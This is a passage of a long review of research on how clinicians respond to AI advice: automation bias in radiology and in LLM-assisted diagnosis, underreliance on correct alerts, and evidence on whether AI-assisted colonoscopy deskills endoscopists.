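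If real jurors reason the same way, a radiologist has a strong incentive to follow up every flag. She could face a lawsuit for dismissing one that turns out to be correct, but nobody will reward her for dismissing a hundred false alarms and sparing those patients further tests. The American meteorologist Leonard Snellman noticed a similar imbalance in forecasting, where colleagues blamed forecasters for departing from the guidance.

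## How often do clinicians accept wrong advice from a system, and why?

A doctor can overrule a system only if she notices that it may be wrong. Researchers test this by giving doctors advice that contains errors, and their results vary widely. Pathologists in one experiment gave in to wrong advice about 7% of the time, while inexperienced radiologists in another misjudged four out of five mammograms when the system's suggestion was wrong. Much of the variation arises because the researchers counted different things. Doctors also reject correct advice, which can harm patients just as much.

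### Commission and omission

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues of two kinds of error that automation leads people to make. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor prescribes a drug because the software wrongly suggested it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumor on a mammogram because the software did not mark it.

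To measure commission errors, researchers need cases in which the system recommends something wrong, and they need to know how often doctors would have made the same mistake by themselves. Suppose a system wrongly reports a fracture on 100 X-rays, and doctors who see its reports agree 40 times. If they would have seen fractures on 30 of those X-rays anyway, the system caused ten errors, not 40. To measure omission errors, researchers need cases in which something is wrong and the system is silent. The comparison with unaided doctors matters even more here, because a tumour that software misses is often hard for people to see too. For both kinds of error, the quantity of interest is

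$$\text{error rate with wrong advice} - \text{error rate on the same cases without advice}.$$

In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers agreed with the AI on 70% of the abnormalities it missed and 76% of its false alarms. These percentages don't show how many errors the AI caused, because readers might have misjudged many of the same scans alone. They ranked scans by risk much less accurately without the AI, with an AUC of 0.69 compared with 0.90 when they used it.

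An acceptance rate for all of a system's advice is even less informative. If doctors accept 95% of the recommendations of a system that is right 95% of the time, they may be rejecting all the errors and nothing else, or they may be rejecting one recommendation in twenty at random and accepting nearly all the errors.

A good system also makes too few errors for a small study, so researchers usually plant them. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases, researchers need 2,500 cases to observe 50 errors. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with sham AI results. The sham results were wrong for 12 X-rays, with eight false alarms and four misses. Each radiologist's unaided reading is the baseline for both kinds of error. However,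 doctors who come across several planted errors in an hour may grow more suspicious than they would be at work.

### Forty-four physicians and a flawed chatbot

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice from a language model. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references. The researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations on three of the six cases for a randomly assigned half of the physicians, and left the recommendations unaltered for the other half.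 About 70% of each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. For each case, a physician named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know the physician's group gave points for each part, so a physician who chose the wrong final diagnosis could still score fairly well.

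| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The reported 14-point difference is larger than the raw 11.6-point gap between the two averages because it comes from a statistical model, which estimates how far apart the groups would have been if they had been alike in the other respects it accounts for. With only 22 physicians in each group, one group can easily be a little stronger by chance, and adjusting for that can move the result a few points in either direction. The two figures do not conflict, because the raw gap lies well inside the confidence interval.

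Both figures understate the effect of a single piece of wrong advice, because they are averages that include three cases in which everyone received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the raw gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points. It would have been larger among the physicians who read the advice.

However, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so it only compares bad advice with good advice. Suppose physicians working alone would have scored 62% on the three flawed cases, and good advice raised this to 85%. The raw gap would then have been the same even if the bad advice had no effect. Some of the gap may therefore come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other, and the trial can't show how much.

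### Would a colleague's bad advice do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, and that bad advice from a human colleague has the same effect. Automation bias refers to a habit of deferring to machines in particular, and physicians who give some weight to a plausible but wrong suggestion are not necessarily showing it.

To separate the effect of automation from the effect of wrong advice in general, researchers would need to give the same wrong advice to two groups of doctors, telling one that it came from an AI system and the other that it came from a colleague, while a third group got no advice. Comparing the AI group with the group without advice would measure the harm, and comparing it with the colleague group would show how much of that harm was due to automation.

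In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all the accompanying advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made both the radiologists and the other physicians much less accurate, and the stated source made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as readily.

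In the study by Gaube and colleagues, about 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. Two cases per doctor is a small sample, and the study had no group without advice, so some of these doctors might have misdiagnosed both X-rays anyway.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found that radiologists were more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. Four radiologists gave a second opinion on mammograms that either an AI system or another radiologist had marked first. When the first reading was wrong, their odds of reaching the right answer were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew the source of the first reading, in 19.1% of cases compared with 13.6%. But the AI's errors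 may have been easier to spot, because the radiologists had read a summary of its common failures beforehand and many of its false alarms were harmless calcium deposits, which are fairly easy to dismiss. They corrected 63% of its false alarms about large deposits and only 21% of those about benign masses.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right that much of the effect is not specific to machines. It is still a concern, because a system reaches far more patients than a colleague does. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors typically ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves. A system can give advice on every case before the doctor has formed an opinion, and it can make the same error in every hospital that uses it.

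### A traffic light for each answer

In a second trial, the Lahore team tried to make physicians more alert to bad advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families.

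Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be trivial or large enough to offset much of the harm measured in the first trial. The overall score also doesn't show whether physicians caught more errors without starting to doubt good advice. Nor do the trial's results separate the effects of the general accuracy figure and the traffic light.

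The remedy may work less well on errors that researchers did not insert. Other models will probably flag a mistake that a researcher has added to otherwise sound advice, but they may be less likely to flag one that ChatGPT makes by itself, because models trained on similar text can make the same errors. A green light beside a wrong answer then gives the doctor another reason to believe it.

### Wrong prompts on mammograms

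In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

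| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures are among the most dramatic in the field, but the radiologists never rated the mammograms unaided, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured responses to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product.

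In a 2026 experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms, first alone and at least a month later with AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before making their own decision, they followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of the altered cases. When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct rating to match it in 33.9%. Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own opinion before looking at the AI's, but the order made little difference in his experiment.

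Studies can also miss the effect of wrong advice if they record only how clinicians categorize a case and not how they manage the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* examined radiology residents working with misleading AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases in which they chose the correct BI-RADS category, the residents still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

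*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on omission errors. Ten experienced readers from the English breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers had chosen the mammograms so that the system missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Because the same people read the same images both times, neither poor eyesight nor difficult cases can explain the drop.

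Eye-tracking showed that the readers also looked less carefully at the cancers the system had missed, making 0.44 fixations per second, down from 0.47. Such a small difference hardly explains a 32-point fall in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the tumour and decided it was harmless because the system had not marked it.

Taib and colleagues found no such harm from false alarms. Readers' specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% with AI on mammograms the system had wrongly marked. The suspicion score shown with each mark may be the reason, because a low score may reassure a reader who is already worried. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it without AI,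 but only two did with AI.

A system that causes omission errors can still help patients overall. Taib's test was set up so that the AI missed 35% of the cancers, while the Swedish screening trial found more cancers with AI than without. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane cites another study, published a week after Taib's, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists.

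### Why doctors accept wrong advice

One proposed cause is the effort of checking. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care. They found automation bias even in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis in which the system's answer was hard to verify. The prevailing view had been that the bias arises only when people do several things at once, as pilots do. The pattern comes from very different studies, few of which compared the bias statistically with a control condition.

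More direct tests have given mixed results. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged and acted on incorrect alerts, but harder tasks and interruptions made neither problem worse. Pesapane's radiologists read the mammograms a third time with coloured maps of the areas that had influenced the AI. They followed wrong advice about half as often, in 17.8% of cases, but the maps always came last, when the radiologists had had the most practice. In a randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice. A map shows which areas influenced the AI, but a doctor still has to work out whether the AI's conclusion is right.

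Goddard's systematic review, which Ethical Psychology (2026) summarises, lists time pressure, workload and task complexity as possible reasons clinicians accept wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on pathologists, who gave their own answers before seeing the AI's. It found automation bias in about 7% of cases, counting only errors that would probably not have occurred without the AI. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, although it seemed to make them more serious. With so few errors to compare, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on their frequency, and a time limit in a study only weakly reproduces the pressure of a crowded clinic.

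Doctors may also be less watchful when a system is rarely wrong. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial on Taib's study by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that people used to a good system may not notice when an update makes it worse. If this is right, experiments with errors in 30% or 50% of cases could underestimate how often doctors overlook the rare errors of a good system. None of the experiments with doctors described above tested this by varying the error rate.

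Many people suspect that language models are especially persuasive because they write fluently. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. The first Lahore trial did not test it either, because both groups read equally fluent text. In an experiment discussed in *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), people rated a system as more reliable and trustworthy when it adapted its explanations to their emotions, although its predictions were the same. The experiment did not measure whether they accepted more wrong advice. Researchers could test the effect of fluency by giving doctors the same wrong diagnosis in polished prose, in blunt notes and as a bare label.

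Experienced clinicians are less likely to accept some kinds of wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers examined brain scans on which AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI's marks, but only seven with them. Very experienced readers judged 19 of 30 unremarkable both with and without the marks. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

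But Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and they still missed many more cancers when the system marked nothing. Experience may protect people better against commission errors than against omission errors. An expert can recognise a false mark as a harmless loop of blood vessel, but when the system marks nothing, she has no particular spot to check. The studies used different tasks and few readers, so this remains a guess. The doctors most easily misled may also gain the most from a good system. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, correct AI advice with marks on the image helped non-specialists considerably.

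In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors stop trusting a bad system once they see its results. They gave 105 physicians 60 patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered in both groups.

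The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50. They overrated it for the "sensitive" patients because they gave them more treatment and so saw more of them recover, and left too few untreated to learn how many would have recovered anyway. Physicians with a better opinion of AI were no more likely to follow the labels. Vinas and colleagues did not test labels from a human expert, so Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection applies here too. But the experiment shows that quick feedback, which weather forecasters get and doctors mostly lack, does not correct a false belief if people's decisions determine which outcomes they see.

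### Correct advice that doctors reject

Underreliance is harder to notice, because a patient whose doctor dismissed a correct warning may not be diagnosed until years later. Some of the best evidence comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women. If any of them flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the recall rates and the share of recalled women who had cancer. Multiplying the two gives the number of cancers found per 1,000 flagged mammograms.

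| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |

The radiologists recalled women flagged only by the AI about a third as often as those flagged only by one colleague, yet found twice as many cancers per flag. They may therefore have dismissed some cancers that the AI had correctly detected. Karin Dembrower, who led the study, and her colleagues allow that the signs on those mammograms may simply have been harder for a human to see. The high yield also comes from the women the radiologists chose to recall, who were presumably the most suspicious cases. The researchers plan to count the cancers that later appear in women who were not recalled,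 which will show more directly how many cancers the radiologists missed by dismissing the AI's flags.

Sossavi and colleagues found 13 readings in which the second radiologist dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, whereas no second radiologist dismissed a cancer that a colleague had found. The missed cancers were mostly small masses or faint asymmetries. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the system's many false alarms may have worn the radiologists out, or that its boxes were drawn too loosely to direct their attention. Scepticism helped these radiologists catch the AI's false alarms, but it may also have led them to dismiss some of its correct detections.

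The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* were reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted their first answer, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Answering first may protect people from bad advice but also make good advice less useful to them. Underreliance may also partly explain why GPT-4 did not significantly help the physicians in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Some may have read a better answer from GPT-4 and kept their own, but others may have asked it poor questions.

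In other studies, overreliance is the more common error. The physicians in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) ranked AI models' outputs by how willing they were to rely on them. For one model, they trusted 23.9% of the wrong answers and distrusted 4.6% of the correct ones. These were stated preferences, which may not match what physicians do in practice, since Gaube's radiologists followed advice they had rated poorly.

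How often doctors ignore alerts is as uninformative as how often they accept advice. A doctor in Michigan who ignored every alert from Epic's original sepsis model would have been right about seven times in eight, but she would also have missed every patient the model had correctly identified. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so a doctor who has learned to click past every alert loses that benefit.

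Doctors who disagree with a system are often right. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. At least five radiologists disagreed with the software in 86 instances, and they were right in 76, including 52 where the software had missed a fracture. However, agreement among five radiologists is much stronger evidence than one radiologist's doubt, and the children's bones may have differed from those in the software's training data.

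Evidence from ordinary clinics is scarcer. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of heart tracings on which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the error in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial in which a chatbot questioned patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's report from those of doctors who had not, which suggests that the doctors did not simply copy its assessments. The trial doesn't show whether doctors would have noticed a serious mistake in a report, because the researchers planted none.

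## Do experienced clinicians lose skill when they work with AI?

The experiments on wrong advice measured what doctors do while a system is running. Almost all measurements of how well doctors who have used AI work without it come from colonoscopy. Computer-aided detection (CADe) can be on one day and off the next, so researchers can calculate the adenoma detection rate (ADR) with and without it. A Polish study found a large fall in unaided detection after AI was introduced. A Japanese study and a Norwegian one found none.

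### Four Polish centres

The Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), covers 19 endoscopists at four centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average. The centres introduced CADe in late 2021, and from then on the software switched automatically between days on and days off. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

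| | Before AI arrived | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With at least one adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| ADR | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of patients in whom they found adenomas, fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth in relative terms.

The evidence for deskilling comes from comparing one autumn with the following winter. The study is sometimes described as a randomised trial of deskilling, but nobody assigned endoscopists at random to work with or without AI, and the study had no group who went without it over the same months. The four centres did belong to a randomised trial, called ACCEPT, and after the AI software was introduced, the date of a patient's examination decided whether it was on. This makes AI days and non-AI days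 in the same winter fairly comparable.

Later papers have also misreported the size of the fall. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes it as a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy, but ADR does not measure diagnostic accuracy.

### Detection with the software on

The last column of the table fits poorly with the deskilling explanation. If the endoscopists had lost only some of their unaided ability to spot adenomas, the software should have made up for much of the loss whenever it was on. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, CADe raised ADR by 8.1 points on average, so doctors who had managed 28.4% alone might have reached the mid-thirties with help, but they reached only 25.3%. Over all 1,382 procedures after AI was introduced, with and without it, ADR was 24.0%, 4.5 points below the earlier level.

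A change that affected every examination would explain this more simply. Suppose the doctors lost no skill, but the patients who came that winter had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had less time for each patient, and this lowered ADR by six points on all days. If the software then added three points, ADR would have been 22.4% without AI and 25.4% with it, which are almost exactly the recorded figures.

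Deskilling could produce the same figures, but only if using CADe made endoscopists less careful about looking behind the folds of the colon. CADe marks only what the camera shows, so they would then miss adenomas whether the software was on or off. It is less obvious why the software would weaken this part of the work, because it does not steer the camera. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out much. The three-point gap between AI days and non-AI days has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.5 to 7.5 points. After adjustment, the difference between AI-assisted procedures and those done before the software was introduced was not statistically significant either.

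Budzyń and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same column. A trial that started after the introduction would have shown a three-point gain from the software, although both of its groups were doing worse than the same doctors had done in the autumn. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, told Healthcare in Europe that the unaided colonoscopies in earlier randomised trials may therefore not represent ordinary unaided practice. His concern is reasonable, because doctors in such trials often alternate between working with and without AI, but the Polish figures are relevant to it only if AI caused the fall.

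### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme until December. The four centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose by 74%, from 795 to 1,382. The doctors' total workload may have risen much less, because these examinations replaced screening ones, which the study did not count. The patients may have changed more than the workload did, since people who had been waiting could have had milder complaints than those the centres had seen promptly. The recorded reasons for referral look broadly similar in the two periods, but the reason was unknown for 35% of patients in the first and 40% in the second.

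Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the colon while withdrawing the camera. If the endoscopists hurried because they had more colonoscopies to do, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. The odds ratio for finding an adenoma after the introduction of AI was 0.70 before adjustment and 0.69 after it. Patients were slightly younger after the introduction, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and the doctors found adenomas in only 15% of patients under 60, compared with 36% of those aged 60 or over. But there were also more men, who tend to have more adenomas. The adjustment for age was coarse, because it only divided patients into those under 60 and those aged 60 or over. The analysis also could not account for anything the centres had not recorded.

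The fall varied greatly from centre to centre.

| Centre | ADR before | ADR after, AI off | Change in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Centres 1 and 3 had started highest and fell furthest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually high rate over 200 patients probably owes some of it to luck, and its luck is unlikely to be as good the next time. The same pattern appears among the doctors. The five women's ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women performed about a quarter of the unaided procedures after AI was introduced but account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. It seems more likely that the women's autumn figure was unusually high than that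 AI deskilled them so much more than the men.

Regression to the mean cannot easily explain the whole fall, though, because it should pull low rates up as well as high rates down, and no centre improved. If chance alone were responsible, the four centres' combined rate must have been unusually high in autumn or unusually low in winter, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

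The rate of advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones that are more likely to become cancer, barely changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgement, lists this among the objections to the study and calls it hard to reconcile with real skill loss. That seems too strong, because large growths are easier to see, and an endoscopist could become worse at finding small flat ones while still finding nearly all the large ones. The study also included only about 90 advanced adenomas, and the confidence interval is compatible with a rise or fall of almost half. The figure does show that the missing adenomas were mostly of the less dangerous kind.

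The speed of the fall is another reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. The endoscopists did an average of about 39 of the 734 procedures with AI, plus some of the 400 that the researchers left out. If lost skill explains the fall, doctors who had done thousands of colonoscopies lost a fifth of their detections after a few dozen procedures with AI, while still doing nearly half of their work without it. That is very fast for the loss of an ability, though perhaps not for a change in effort or habit.

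### The letters to the journal

The journal later printed several letters about the study. In one, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the doctors had undergone "skill reallocation". On this view, an endoscopist who can count on the software to spot polyps pays less attention to each frame and more to exposing the whole lining, telling dangerous growths from harmless ones and deciding what to do next. They compare this with the effects of calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if a hospital lets the skill of finding polyps unaided disappear.

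Reallocation is possible, but van de Sande and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they write that the study shows it already happening. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure where the doctors directed their attention. If the doctors had exposed more of the lining, the software would probably have found more adenomas on AI days than the doctors found alone in the autumn, but ADR was lower on those days.

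Levartovsky and Kopylov, gastroenterologists in Israel, suggested that the study could instead have understated the harm, because its ADR left out sessile serrated lesions. These flat growths can also become cancer and are hard to see. If AI weakens visual search, doctors would probably start to miss them first. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed in their reply that this was plausible and needed testing. They described their study as designed to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions, though many people who cite it are more certain of its result. They wrote that the field now needs trials to find out whether the effect is genuine.

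### Three years at a Japanese hospital

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms, so the doctors worked both with and without it throughout. The researchers drew two matched groups of 2,356 from 5,717 eligible patients, one examined with CADe and one without. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

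Okumura and colleagues followed detection over time with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In its simplest form this is

$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - r),$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the doctor found an adenoma in patient $i$ and 0 if not, and $r$ is a target rate. With a target of 25%, each success adds 0.75 and each examination without an adenoma subtracts 0.25. The line climbs while the doctor is beating the target and sinks while she is falling short, so a lasting loss of skill would show up as a downward bend.

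No such bend appeared in the procedures without CADe. Endoscopists whose ADR was at least 25% before CADe was introduced improved when working without it, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change. Regression to the mean would have lowered the first group's ADR, so the measured gain probably understates their improvement.

The study's weakness is that it had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used CADe. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, and that improvement could hide a loss caused by the software. Suppose practice alone would have raised a group's ADR from 30% to 36%, but reliance on AI lowered it by three points. The researchers would have recorded a rise to 33% and no deskilling. Similarly, the weaker detectors' ADR stayed flat, which could mean either that nothing changed or that a gain from practice and a loss from AI cancelled out.

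*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, welcomes the result as the first robust evidence that long-term use of CADe does not deskill endoscopists. It notes that the study came from one centre and that some of the system's developers were among the authors. It wrongly reports that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists. All 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

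Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point to a more worrying result in the Japanese data, where high-grade adenomas (which are close to becoming cancer) and invasive cancers were both significantly more common in the group examined without CADe. Henry and East suggest that the software distracts doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones.

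*Reply to Henry and East* reports high-grade adenomas at 4.6% without CADe (79) and 3.0% with it (72), and invasive cancers at 1.8% (31) and 0.7% (16). These percentages are not shares of patients, because 79 out of 2,356 patients is 3.4%. They would fit if the researchers divided by the number of growths found, which would be about 1,700 without CADe and 2,400 with it. In that case, much of the contrast arises because finding hundreds of extra tiny adenomas lowers the share of serious ones, even if the doctors miss none of them. Per patient, high-grade adenomas were almost equally common in the two groups.

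The difference in cancers remains, at 31 patients or lesions against 16. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and the researchers argue that detecting growths of that size would hardly depend on CADe, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed. This is more plausible than dozens of experts overlooking two-centimetre tumours because of CADe. But it weakens the study as a whole, because patients who differed in their risk of cancer may also have differed in their number of adenomas.

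### Norwegian endoscopists after the software was gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists, including six experienced ones who had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, worked first without CADe, then with it, and then without it again. The experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using CADe, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards.

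These six doctors each performed about 180 colonoscopies with CADe, several times as many as the Polish doctors had. The odds ratio for the last phase against the first was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. In percentage points, that interval runs from a fall of about five to a rise of about two. A fall as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. Three of the six doctors got worse and three got better, and with so few doctors, the average depends a good deal on who took part.

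The result does not refute the Polish study, for two reasons. First, CADe did not help the experienced Norwegians, and some of the endoscopists found its sound disturbing. If they paid it little attention, they did not rely on it enough to lose skill. Second, and Pedersen and colleagues stress this reason, the Polish doctors were still using AI on alternate days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling may therefore be temporary and disappear after doctors stop using the software. The final phase lasted for months, so a dip of two or three weeks at its start would hardly have affected the average.

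The Norwegian design also has faults. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so changes over time could mask an effect, as in the Japanese study. The endoscopists judged polyp size by eye, so a doctor who began to estimate sizes as slightly larger would seem to have kept her skill even if it had declined. Mori co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian papers, so their disagreement is not between rival research groups.

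### How working with AI could weaken unaided work

Researchers have suggested several ways that using AI could make doctors perform worse when they work without it. These differ in how quickly the harm would appear and how long it would last.

Doctors may search less of the image when they use computer-aided polyp detection (CADe). Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, tracked the eyes of 21 people with varying experience of colonoscopy as they watched 29 video clips, once with CADe and once without. With the software on, their eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen, and they mistook normal lining for polyps more often. They did not react to polyps any faster, although the software was faster than they were. Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that endoscopists wait for the software's markings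 instead of looking for polyps.

Where an endoscopist looks can make a large difference to the adenoma detection rate (ADR). The American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a randomised trial in which a screen-mounted tracker followed the gaze of 18 endoscopists to get them to look at the outer parts of the picture. ADR was 53.3% with this guidance and 39.2% without it, and the examinations took about as long. The difference is more than twice the size of the Polish fall, even though no one had become better at recognising adenomas. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* gives a reason. A viewer may need to rest her gaze on a lesion for at least a tenth of a second to notice it, so she can miss a small adenoma when her eyes jump across the screen.

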